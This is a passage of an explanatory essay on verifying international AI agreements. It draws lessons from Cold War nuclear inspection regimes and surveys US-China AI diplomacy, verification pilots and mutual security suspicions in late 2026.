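The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem when they discussed a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that summer still allowed underground tests.

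If a data centre had one false alarm a day and the prover accepted only seven visits a year, investigators would have to settle about 98% of the alarms in the audit room.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which had a similar first stage and came from the same factory in Votkinsk, Russia. To tell the two apart, American inspectors lived there for 13 years and checked what left through the gate, an arrangement called *portal monitoring*. They could measure large containers, X-ray the part of a missile that distinguished the two types, and have a few canisters opened each year. They didn't have to watch the production line. Soviet inspectors did the same job at a factory in Utah.

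The gateway applies the same idea to information by checking what leaves while letting most of the work inside stay secret. But unlike a missile, which is too big to leave by an unchecked route, a message can escape through a power cable.

The dispute procedures at Votkinsk may be more useful to copy than the equipment. If inspectors and their hosts could not settle a question about an object, the hosts photographed it and each side kept a copy. Unresolved cases went to a joint commission. In March 1990 several missiles left the factory without an X-ray because the two governments disagreed about how to operate the machine. They negotiated a solution and the treaty survived, probably partly because both governments wanted to keep it.

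The two countries also tested their methods together in the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, in which each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. Amodo Design presents the experiment as an inspiration for AI verification. A joint trial on a small cluster without secret models could measure the normal rate of false alarms before anyone's security depended on the verification system.

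### Where governments stood in late 2026

Washington and Beijing were talking about AI, but their published results did not include access to data centres. The incident channel they agreed on in September was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Before the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models. Afterwards he reported an agreement that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks. President Trump has said he opposes any "globalist regulation" of the technology.

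Observers expected little more in the near term. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

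Pressure to prepare the tools was growing in the United States. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed such tools with the White House. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, is less sure that a slowdown would do more good than harm, but it recommends faster work on verification between parties that distrust each other (Fist, Khan and colleagues, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*).

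Chinese and Western researchers also did some research together. Their paper *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and ways to do research that both countries can trust. The pilots at Amodo Design and Lucid Computing were not trials between governments, though government money paid for Lucid's team of attackers.

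*Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, puts the annual budget of the main US agency for testing AI models at $15 million and that of its British counterpart at almost $90 million. Testing models is a different task from verifying computing, but for scale, the US budget is near the bottom of MIRI's estimate for the cost of materials to shield a single large data centre.

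Either government could find reasons to refuse the other's equipment. In October 2026 the United States ordered its civilian agencies to remove the Chinese company DeepSeek's products from their computer systems. Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) says the order cited risks to supply chains and data security. The same objections would apply more strongly to a Chinese device that reads traffic inside an American AI company. China has similar suspicions. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied having installed any.

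China may also be reluctant to reveal how many chips it has. Bessent said in November that China was probably many years behind in making chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A complete register would help Washington check that judgement and decide where tighter export controls would hurt most. If some chips were smuggled in, declaring them would also give American prosecutors evidence against the suppliers. China might therefore fill in the register honestly only if both governments first promised not to use it for export controls or prosecutions.
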